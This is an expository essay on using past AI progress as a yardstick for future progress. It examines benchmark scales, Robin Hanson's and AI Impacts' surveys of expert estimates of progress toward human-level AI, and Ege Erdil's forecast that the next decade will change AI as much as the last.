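# Using Past Progress as a Yardstick for Future AI Progress

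## Judging future AI progress by the past

People often judge future progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with past progress. For example, a forecaster might expect the next ten years to bring as much change as the last ten, a reviewer might call a new model as big a step as an earlier one, and a company might promise to tighten its safeguards once progress is twice as fast as before. Each uses the progress made over some past period as a unit for measuring later progress. That past period is called the reference period.

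Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, consists of exam questions at roughly high-school and college level. The systems of most interest are frontier models, which are among the most capable at their release. As these models improve, a benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports scores of 93% on MMLU for OpenAI's o3 model and 99% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Other comparisons use a model's inputs, especially its training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

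### Projecting, classifying, setting a threshold

The simplest way to use past progress as a yardstick is to assume that the next period will bring as much progress as the last. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recounts that the economist Robin Hanson made such a projection in 2012 from experts' estimates of progress over the previous 20 years. Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), published about a year after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, explains its projection in more detail. It likens the improvement from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Over those four years, raw training computation grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and better algorithms added a further factor of 10 to 100. *From GPT-4 to AGI* extends both trends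 to the end of 2027, which gives another increase of about 100,000-fold in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). It therefore forecasts a second jump in ability as large as the first.

That forecast assumes that inputs will keep growing at the old rate and that equal growth in inputs will produce equal gains in ability. Either assumption could fail while the other holds. Anyone can check the growth of computation, at least roughly, but gains in ability are much harder to check. No unit measures the difference in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student, and the author concedes that comparisons with human intelligence are "difficult and flawed".

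Deciding whether an advance belongs in the same class as a known earlier one requires no forecast. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvement in both cases, though it warned that no single objective measure of long-run progress exists. The earlier advance can also come from outside AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel placed the AI of 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classifies sudden jumps in the history of technology by how many years of earlier progress each one equaled in a single event. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate,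 and one of 100 years or more is large. A definition is retrospective if it fixes the size of a significant advance by pointing to one that people have already seen.

Some AI companies set thresholds based on past progress, and crossing one obliges the company to act. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), treats a doubled rate of AI progress as grounds for stronger safeguards if the automation of research is a plausible cause. The rate has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets a threshold, and gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a "generational" improvement. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI provides no way to measure whether a later step is as large. The objection would also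 apply to a reviewer's loose comparison, but it matters more for a threshold, because people who disagree about the size of a step may then disagree about whether the company must act.

### Why an earlier advance serves as the unit

The terms people might otherwise use to describe AI progress, such as "transformative" and "meaningful progress", are vague. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found that "transformative" is used in the literature for anything from a modest reorganisation of industries, which AI has arguably caused already, to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. An earlier advance is a clearer reference point because people already know it. Two people who cannot agree on what intelligence is may both have used GPT-3 and GPT-4 and remember the difference.

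In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, because they thought it meant the "fourth industrial revolution" they had heard about, a phrase that usually refers to something far smaller. To correct them, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

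*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a problem even for readers who have the right revolution in mind. Open Philanthropy's early writing on the subject gave examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change "comparable" to that revolution. "Comparable" is now the vague term instead of "transformative". This is still some gain, because people can argue about a chart of six measures in a way that they cannot argue about the word "transformative" alone, but remembering the same event does not by itself give them a way to measure it.

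A common measure of AI progress has recently become a practical need. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. The company suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Perplexity can be exact but still falls short as a common yardstick. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they rest on the company's internal code.

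### The choices behind every comparison

Anyone who compares new progress with past progress has to choose what to measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the range of options with the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton. One could measure the cotton it cleans per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton a worker cleans with it per day in actual use, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, the number of gins in use, or the number of injured workers. A new gin might double the laboratory figure without changing the others. The researchers add that the available data often determined which of these kinds of measures they studied.

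How much progress AI has made also depends on what is counted. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that daily life does not feel all that different from a decade earlier, but also that OpenAI now has an AI that outdoes most of its smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. Both statements can be true, so "the next ten years will bring as much as the last ten" could be a modest forecast or a startling one, depending on which of them the speaker has in mind. A list of things to count can also go out of date. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do at the time. It does not include question answering, programming or mathematics, which looked like central abilities by 2025.

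The reference period matters just as much. AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that had been gaining two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the technology is 95 years ahead of its trend. Now suppose that two units a year was the average over a long, slow period, and that the technology had gained 20 units a year in the decade before the jump. At that rate, 200 units equal ten years of progress, and the technology is only five years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to report as a discontinuity. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a 2007 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years of earlier progress.

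There is no rule for choosing which stretch of history to measure progress against. If a trend is flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbs, AI Impacts may compare a later point with the climb alone. Its researchers also revise their view of a trend as new data points arrive, because a steep stretch can look like noise after a few slow years, or like the start of a faster era after a few more fast ones. They conclude that a faster era has begun after two jumps in a row, but not after one. This convention is reasonable, but someone using a different one would find different jumps in the same data.

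Comparisons with past progress also depend on whether people fix the criteria beforehand or choose them once they know the result. For its comparison of GPT models, Epoch AI picked benchmarks that were widely cited in each period, particularly ones on which the older model had struggled. It had little choice, since most of the tests on which GPT-3 scored non-trivially had saturated before GPT-5 came out. But a new model has plenty of room to improve on a test where the old one did badly, so large gains in both periods partly result from this selection. AI Impacts acknowledges a similar bias in its own collection, which it built by looking for technologies that seemed to have improved abruptly.

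Forecasters guard against hindsight with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, and defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It is compared with professionals as of 2025, so the standard does not rise if workers later improve. The panel must still use some judgement, since its own agreement settles the question.

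Without criteria set in advance, people tend to revise the test after a machine has passed it. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how chess seemed to require reasoning until computers played it well, after which people called it mere tree search. Setting criteria in advance prevents this kind of revision, but it doesn't ensure that the criteria measure anything important. "An AI publishes a book of fiction" may sound like a demanding milestone, but a simple program called Racter had met it by 1984 with a volume of near-nonsense, which found a publisher because a computer had written it.

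### Three scores on one benchmark

The remaining choice is the scale, which can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees on the test, the period and the rules. Suppose the best AI system scores 20% on a benchmark, the best system a year later scores 60%, and the best a year after that scores 90%. Whether progress slowed down, sped up or held steady depends on the scale.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | First year's change | Second year's change |
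|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks right | 20% | 60% | 90% | up 40 points | up 30 points |
| Share of tasks wrong | 80% | 40% | 10% | down to a half | down to a quarter |
| Odds of success (right ÷ wrong) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 9 | sixfold | sixfold |

Progress slowed in the second year when measured in percentage points, but sped up when measured by error rate, which halved in the first year and fell by three quarters in the second. Progress was constant when measured by the odds of success, which grew by the same factor each year.

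The choice of scale affects every use of past progress as a yardstick. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20% to 60% in one year and to 90% in the next. The second gain is smaller than the first in percentage points, larger in halvings of the error rate, and equal in the factor by which the odds of a correct answer increase. A company that has promised to act when progress doubles would have to act if it counts halvings of the error rate, because there was one in the first year and two in the second. It would not have to act on either of the other scales. A forecaster who expects the third year's progress to match the second's would predict a score of 120% using points, which is impossible, 97.5% using the error rate, and about 98.2% using odds.

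When Epoch AI compared GPT models, it reported gains in percentage points for simplicity, but noted that a rise from 90% to 95% is arguably harder, and more significant, than one from 50% to 55%. The rise from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds of success, from 9:1 to 19:1, while the rise from 50% to 55% improves them by 22%.

Each scale suits a different purpose. If people redo by hand whatever the system gets wrong, the labour it saves rises in step with its share of right answers, so percentage points are the natural measure. Someone who wants to leave the system running unattended cares how many tasks it attempts, on average, up to and including its first failure. That number is the reciprocal of the error rate, and it goes from 1.25 to 2.5 to 10. Odds fit the idea that success depends on the system's skill relative to the task's difficulty, much as chess ratings treat the result of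 a game as depending on the relative skill of the two players.

The test may also be at fault. If the answer key is wrong on 8 questions in every 100, so that correct answers to them earn nothing, the system's real errors fell from 72 to 32 to 2. The odds of a correct answer on the sound questions then no longer grow at a constant rate. The three scores are the same either way, so they can't be used alone to determine which reading is right. That requires knowing the tasks and what someone wants the system to do.

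## Estimating how much of the way to human-level AI has been covered

To project past progress to human-level AI, a forecaster needs to know how fast the work has gone and how much of it remains. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson estimated both by asking researchers with about twenty years' experience in a field of AI how far that field had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. Each answer is a fraction, which a forecaster can convert into a date by assuming a constant rate of progress.

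### The answers, field by field

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI, a subfield based on probability theory, and the other talks made him consider how far the field had come. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true of their video and 7.9% as describing something salient in it. Hanson guessed that probability-related AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

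Hanson kept asking experts this question until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects their answers. In the table, "constraint satisfaction" means finding values that meet a set of conditions, for example when making a timetable without clashes.

| Year | Field | Respondent | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability in AI | Hanson and a few others | 5–10% | steady |
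| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | steady |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | steady |
| 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall | under 1% | no answer |
| 2013 | Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | no answer |
| 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | past human level before the period began | no answer |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | under 1% | faster |
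| 2014 | Early human vision | Timothy Meese | 5% | slower |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | No particular field | Margaret Boden | 5% | no answer |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | David Kelley | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz | at human level when the period began, now beyond it | no answer |
| 2016 | Language | Henry Kautz | 10% | faster in the last 5 years |
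| 2016 | Robotics | Jeff Legault | 5% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | under 0.5% | no answer |

The answer from Peter Norvig, another AI researcher, does not fit the table. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. That is a huge change for anyone who needs a translation, but he also agreed with Cardie's estimate of 20%.

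These are the opinions of about fifteen people whom Hanson happened to meet at conferences, workshops and private events, not a random sample, and most fields are represented by only one person. People who assessed the same or neighbouring fields sometimes disagreed. Faltings and Kautz thought constraint satisfaction had reached human level decades ago, while Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put progress there at 10% and slowing. Cardie's 2013 figure for language was twice the one Kautz gave three years later, although Kautz also thought progress had recently sped up.

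All three people or groups who saw a steady pace of progress answered in 2012, while all four who saw acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016. Three of those four placed the change within the previous five years. For those three, a twenty-year average combines a long slow period with a short fast one and does not show which pace will continue.

### From a share to a date

Let f be the share of the distance to human-level AI that a field covered in twenty years, measured from where it stood at the start. Its average speed was f/20 of the distance per year, and 1 − f remains, so at a constant rate the time left is 20(1 − f)/f years. A share of 5% leaves 380 years, 10% leaves 180 and 20% leaves 80. Husfeldt's answer of under 0.5% implies more than 3,980 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

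The formula is very sensitive to f when f is small. The two ends of Hanson's own range of 5–10% imply estimates 200 years apart, even though the range sounds fairly precise.

Acceleration matters even more. At a constant rate, the middle of his range, 7.5% in two decades, leaves about 247 years. If the field covered 3.75% in each of those decades, and each future decade covers twice the distance of the one before, the next three decades will add 7.5%, 15% and 30%. That leaves 40% of the distance, which the fourth decade, at a pace of 60%, covers in under seven years, for a total of about 37 years. If each decade covers only one and a half times the distance of the one before, the total is about 54 years.

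A respondent could easily fail to notice that such an acceleration had begun. If progress had already been doubling each decade, the field would have covered 2.5% of the distance in the first decade and 5% in the second, and human level would be about 33 years off. To distinguish that history from steady progress, a researcher would have to remember whether each decade covered 3.75% of the distance or about a percentage point more or less. Probably nobody can do this for a quantity that has never been measured. Deceleration has an equally drastic effect. If each decade covers half as much as the one before, the field will cover only another 3.75% in total and never reach human level.

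### Judging a field as people once conceived it

Hanson later clarified that he wanted people to judge a field of AI as it was conceived twenty years earlier. He explained that in hindsight one can always define areas in which AI has made great progress, and he wanted to avoid that selection bias.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in 1992 researchers divided AI into ten fields, and that each had covered 5% of its distance by 2012. In the same period, two new fields formed around techniques that happened to work, and each got 60% of the way. A survey based on the 2012 list of twelve fields finds average progress of about 14%, which leaves 121 years at the same rate, while a survey based on the 1992 list finds 5%, which leaves 380. The later list includes the two new fields because they succeeded, but it omits new ideas from the same years that failed and never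 became fields, so those failures do not lower the average.

But the rule also excludes the two new fields even if they turn out to matter more than the other ten. Large language models are the obvious example, since a single system trained to predict text can translate, answer questions and write programs. Experts on translation and question answering can each report progress in their own field, but no expert in a 1992 field would be responsible for reporting that one system now does all of these tasks. Ng's 2016 list of AI abilities had similar gaps within ten years.

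Some gaps in Hanson's data don't come from the rule, though. None of his respondents spoke about programming or proving theorems, although AI researchers were working on both long before 1992. He didn't meet, or didn't ask, the people who could have told him about them. A larger survey could fill these gaps. It could also cover old and new fields separately, to show how much of the apparent progress depends on which fields are included.

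### The larger survey and its much earlier date

In 2016 AI Impacts asked many more people a similar question, as part of a survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded. Grace (2025) counts four editions of the survey, including the 2016 one.

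According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), respondents first named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then considered where the area was when they started, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", and estimated what fraction of the way from that starting point to human level the area had come. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, leaving out those that put progress at 100% or more.

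For each person, it divided the years spent in the area by the fraction covered to get the total time needed, then subtracted the years already spent and another four to count from 2020. The median was 36 years, which points to 2056. The same procedure applied to Hanson's data gives 372 years, or 2392. A single answer of 5% from 2012, such as Mitchell's, implies the same figure, since it gives 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

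Much of the gap comes from the reference period. Hanson used a fixed twenty years, while AI Impacts used each respondent's time in the area. The median career length in the 2016 survey was only six years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2016 with about 2010. Someone who had seen 13% of the distance covered in six years would expect human-level AI in another 40 years, or 36 years from 2020. A veteran looking back over twenty years would have to say that a third of the distance had been covered to imply the same date. Nobody on Hanson's list gave a figure close to that for a field that still had some way to go.

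AI Impacts split its sample by experience to test this explanation:

| Time in the area | Responses | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

AI Impacts offers two readings. Most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case the veterans' averages include many slow years that newcomers never saw. Or newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress. The first reading has some support, since 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field (the table in Grace and colleagues' paper has 65%). But most of those answers also came from people with short careers, so they are weak evidence against the second reading.

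Experience explains only part of the gap, because 142 years is still far less than 372. A veteran of exactly twenty years would have to report about 12% progress to get 142 years, while Hanson's respondents typically reported 5%. The choice of fields may explain some of the remaining difference. The 2016 survey reached only machine-learning researchers, while Hanson also asked about areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no survey respondent named. Chance could also account for a lot, because there were only eight veterans in one group and about fifteen in the other.

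The survey data have an oddity of their own. Respondents who named machine learning as a whole gave answers that imply a median of 32 years, and those who named a narrower area gave answers that imply 44. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level, one would expect its parts to have done so already. (The group sizes AI Impacts reports, 69 and 70, also add up to more than the 107 responses it used.)

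Robin Hanson puts more trust in the estimates of experienced AI researchers than in those of people who think about AI in the abstract. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that abstract thinkers rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, and so say human-level AI is 40 or 50 years away. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years, in his view, knows which obstacles remain. As evidence that the abstract answers are unreliable, he pointed out that people give much later dates when asked about jobs. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues supports this point. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, but the corresponding figure for the full automation of all occupations was 122 years, even though the two outcomes are logically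 almost the same.

The survey gives less support to his claim that concrete questions produce longer estimates. When AI Impacts asked directly when machines would have an even chance of reaching human level, one way of asking gave a median of 40 years from 2016. The question about progress in people's own areas also implies 40 years. If thinking about familiar problems made researchers more pessimistic, the second figure should have been much higher. The match may be partly luck, since other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent answers. Still, it suggests that estimates depend more on who answers than on how concrete the question is.

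### What the method takes for granted

The formula needs a known endpoint, but "human level" can mean many things. Grace and colleagues also asked about specific milestones, and the human standard varied among them. For translation it was a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for folding laundry the median employee of a clothing store, and for a five-kilometre race the fastest runners in the world. Suppose a field has gained 20 units in twenty years, and that an amateur stands 100 units from its starting point and an expert 200. The field has covered 20% of the distance to the amateur, with 80 years to go at the same rate, or 10% of the distance to the expert, with 180 to go. Cardie and Kautz could have disagreed about language by a factor of two simply because they had different human levels in mind.

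The endpoint can also move. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) grants that people who complain about shifting goalposts often have a point, but argues that the shifting is justified. If researchers learn what a task involves only by making progress on it, their estimate of the total distance may grow as they advance, and the share covered may hardly change despite years of real progress.

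In 1983, Hanson read about new demonstrations of AI, concluded that machines must be close to exceeding people at most thinking, and left graduate school in physics to join in. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he draws the lesson that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He means this as a caution against excitement, but it also applies to his survey, which consists entirely of such judgements. Twenty years of experience may improve them, but people with that experience still know much more about past progress than about how much remains.

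If progress is constant, equal stretches of time must also cover equal shares of the distance. Language is the best case for checking this, because two of Hanson's respondents gave figures for it. At Cardie's estimated rate of one percentage point a year, the field would have covered 33% of its 1993 distance by 2026. At Kautz's, it would have covered 15% of its 1996 distance. Neither figure fits what language models can now do. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models complete software engineering tasks that would take a human professional a full day. This requires understanding what someone wants from a written description, which was among the hard problems of language processing in the 1990s. Either the field sped up enormously, or human level was closer than it looked. Wiblin, who presents the piece, finds the recent evidence of acceleration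 less decisive than it first appears and notes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. That is a reason to doubt that AI has reached human level in general, but it doesn't make 15% or 33% plausible for language.

There is less evidence for the other fields. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem but still unloads his own dishwasher. In 2016, researchers expected the reverse order, with laundry-folding robots in about six years and machines that routinely prove publishable theorems in about 43. Aaronson's remark is one person's impression, but it fits the low figures that Dollar and Legault gave for robotics better than it fits any forecast in which all fields advance together.

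Aaronson also proposes a test much like Hanson's rule. He imagines sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years and asks whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of an AI "singularity", a runaway advance in machine intelligence. He answers yes, and he doesn't allow the standard to be changed later. Both tests use the standards of twenty years ago, but Aaronson looks at the most striking news, while Hanson goes through the fields one by one, including those where little has happened, so a person could accept both results.

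Which field's estimate matters more for human-level AI depends on how many fields must reach human level. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield does, and admits that this is an imperfect proxy. If every field on Hanson's list had to reach human level, the estimate for Husfeldt's field would put human-level AI thousands of years away. If language were enough, Cardie's estimate would put it 80 years after 2013. A field can also stay above human level for decades without bringing general ability any closer, as constraint satisfaction has.

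A field can also become unnecessary. Researchers in knowledge representation study how to store facts in a form that programs can reason with, but a language model answers many factual questions without anyone having written the facts in that form. AI might no longer need the field as Shanahan knew it in 1992 to gain the ability it was meant to provide, even if that field is still only a small part of the way to its goal. The survey method still counts the remaining 90% as necessary work.

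### Hanson's later position

Hanson kept his estimate after deep learning took off. In 2019, he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably still at least a century away. He regarded AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, as a large advance but in line with the uneven progress of the previous 70 years, and he saw the enthusiasm around it as another in a series of AI booms. He added that the past is a guide only while researchers face similar problems with similar tools and incentives, and that "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant".

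The main question about Hanson's method is now whether language models are such a change. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E did not persuade him, and he wrote that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. His median date for human-level AI was roughly 2150. He said he was pretty sure it would not come in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. His median date is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from his survey.

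He also defended the date by looking at who gets paid for contributing to the world economy, rather than by asking experts about distance. By his ranking, most of the money went to human workers, with machines a distant second, computers well behind them, and AI a long way last. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he would start to worry about displacement once it was high. Payments are easier to check than a researcher's sense of distance, but a small share can mislead in the same way as a small f. In December 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* put the revenue of AI companies four orders of magnitude below what AI with the abilities of human knowledge workers would earn. That is one ten-thousandth of the way in dollars, or four steps away if revenue grows tenfold at each step.

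## Expecting the next ten years to bring as much change as the last ten

Hanson looked back over twenty years, saw little progress, and expected human-level AI to take a very long time. In March 2025 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, looked back over a decade of much faster progress and concluded that, by default, AI will change as much by 2035 as it had since the mid-2010s. He argues against people who picture future AI as a cheaper, better version of present AI, and he gives examples of forecasters who made that mistake before.

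### Abilities that earlier accounts left out

Erdil's earliest example is Frey and Osborne's *Future of Employment* (2013), an influential estimate of which jobs computers might take over. He quotes its claim that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, so they do best on problems with measurable criteria for success. But programmers don't write the rules a language model uses to answer a question. Clear criteria still help, though now because developers can use them to reward a model for right answers.

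The quotation makes Frey and Osborne look more short-sighted than they were. They go on to argue that machine learning can take over almost any non-routine task for which there is enough data, and they foresee algorithms that write programs to a human's specification. They also describe an earlier case of Erdil's mistake. In 2003, economists gave driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks, and ten years later computers could do much of both.

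Frey and Osborne were less accurate about the exceptions. They thought computers would struggle with creativity, social intelligence and handling irregular objects, and that highly creative jobs would probably stay human for decades. On social intelligence, they noted that chat programs still failed to pass for people, largely because they lacked common sense. By March 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the New York Times had found that most people preferred AI writing to that of authors such as Cormac McCarthy. This falls far short of automating a novelist's job, but it is well beyond what Frey and Osborne expected. Their doubts about handling objects have held up better, since robotics still lags.

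Ng's table comes from *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), an article for executives. He explained that almost all recent progress had come from systems that take an input and quickly produce a simple response, such as reporting whether a photo shows people or transcribing a recording. The table lists examples, but it leaves out image generation and reading comprehension, as well as programming and mathematics.

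A list of current uses isn't a forecast, so these gaps are weak evidence by themselves. But Ng also gave a rule of thumb: AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Nothing in that rule suggested that AI would be writing programs within a few years. Ng allowed for a breakthrough to higher intelligence but saw "no clear path yet". He had led some of the world's best AI teams, so if he couldn't see the path, an economist reading about current systems had little chance of seeing it.

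Erdil's remaining example is the description of AI systems as "prediction machines", which became popular among economists. From 2012 to 2019, the dominant method was supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to label new cases. It therefore seemed natural to conclude that AI would make predictions cheap. Erdil thinks systems that write and draw have overturned this view. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who popularised the phrase, disagree. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), they argue that these tools are still prediction engines that depend on good data and human judgement.

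A language model does produce text by predicting what comes next. But if an essay counts as a prediction, a legal strategy or a proof might too, and then describing AI as predicting text no longer helps anyone guess which tasks it will take on next.

### The kind of change and its size

These examples are good evidence against assuming that AI will keep doing only the kinds of task it does now, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the next change. Someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to gain only one or two abilities over the next decade that nobody has thought to list. To reach his default, Erdil also has to assume that the amount of change will repeat.

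Erdil offers little direct support for this. He points to the jump in mathematics scores when companies began to let models reason at length before answering, and infers that the next decade will bring many more such jumps. One recent jump shows that surprises had not stopped by 2025, but not how often they will come. The past decade is also only one example of how AI progresses. AI was "famously dead" in the early 2000s, as 80,000 Hours puts it, and a forecaster who applied Erdil's default then would have expected another decade of little progress. Instead, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, came to dominate the field.

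Erdil also advises forecasters not to anchor on the present rate of change when they look more than a few years ahead. Expecting the next decade to match the last still means projecting a rate, averaged over ten years. It makes more sense as a rough starting point for people who would otherwise assume that AI will gain no new abilities.

A more definite forecast of how much AI will change requires something to count. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the automation startup Mechanize. Besiroglu counted about one major new ability every three years: complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. He suggested that AI might still need three more abilities to do all remote work: staying coherent over long tasks, acting autonomously, and fully understanding images and other media as well as text. At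 the same rate, AI would gain these in roughly another decade.

But over the same period, training computation grew by a factor of one billion to ten billion, or about a thousandfold for each new ability. Besiroglu estimated that the economy could afford perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. Expecting three new abilities in the next decade assumes that abilities come with time. If they come with computation instead, we should expect about one.

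Patel objected that recent abilities had needed little additional computation. Turning a text predictor into a good chatbot took about 1% more, and training models to reason also took a small share. If autonomy is similar, the remaining tenfold increases in computation matter less. Besiroglu replied that the computation needed for reasoning looks small only in hindsight, because in 2015 nobody had the hardware, data or trained language model to build on.

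Later events have supported Patel on one point. Erdil had said that Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. 80,000 Hours reports that a later Claude model, Fable 5, finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the game, and took 50 hours, which is around human level. Besiroglu had set a harder test, a newly released game with no guides online.

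### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil thinks trends often predict the rate of progress well on tasks that AI already does passably, but badly on tasks it can't do or does very poorly. He thinks most of the economic gains will come from tasks AI can't yet do, so he expects forecasts based on current abilities, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's small estimate of AI's effect on output, to be much too low.

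80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with hotel booking, which takes tens of steps. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 1% of the time. That rises to about 12% at 90% accuracy per step and about 82% at 99%. Someone who counts completed bookings therefore sees almost no success, then a little, then a useful product. For remote work and robotics, Erdil says, there weren't even good benchmarks in 2025, and a straight line through AI's low scores might have put success centuries away.

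Trends can also fail on tasks that AI does passably. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article's author forecast that AI's score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated it by September 2026.

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999, when he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer speed to predict human-level AI in 2029. Erdil lists resources that should be enough to build a system that can do any mental task a person can:

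| Resource | Amount | Basis | Available in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to run it | 10¹⁵ operations per second | estimated computation in a brain | yes |
| Computation to train it | 10²⁴ operations | the same rate for a billion seconds, about 30 years | yes |
| Training data | what a person takes in over a lifetime of learning | human learning | yes, for most tasks |
| Training algorithm | under 100 megabytes, discoverable with far less than 10⁴⁵ operations | size of the genome, and physical limits on the computation evolution could have done | no |

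Only the algorithm is missing, and nobody knows how much computation it will take to find it. Erdil therefore spreads the probability of finding it evenly across the factors of ten between the computation people have used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. He expects the cumulative total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth would cover three of the 15 factors of ten, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Starting from 10²⁶, the chance would be about 16%. He halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

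The even spread reflects ignorance, and the result depends heavily on it. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises the result from 20% to 30%. The method also gives only the probability of human-level AI, which could arrive after a decade with more or less change than the last.

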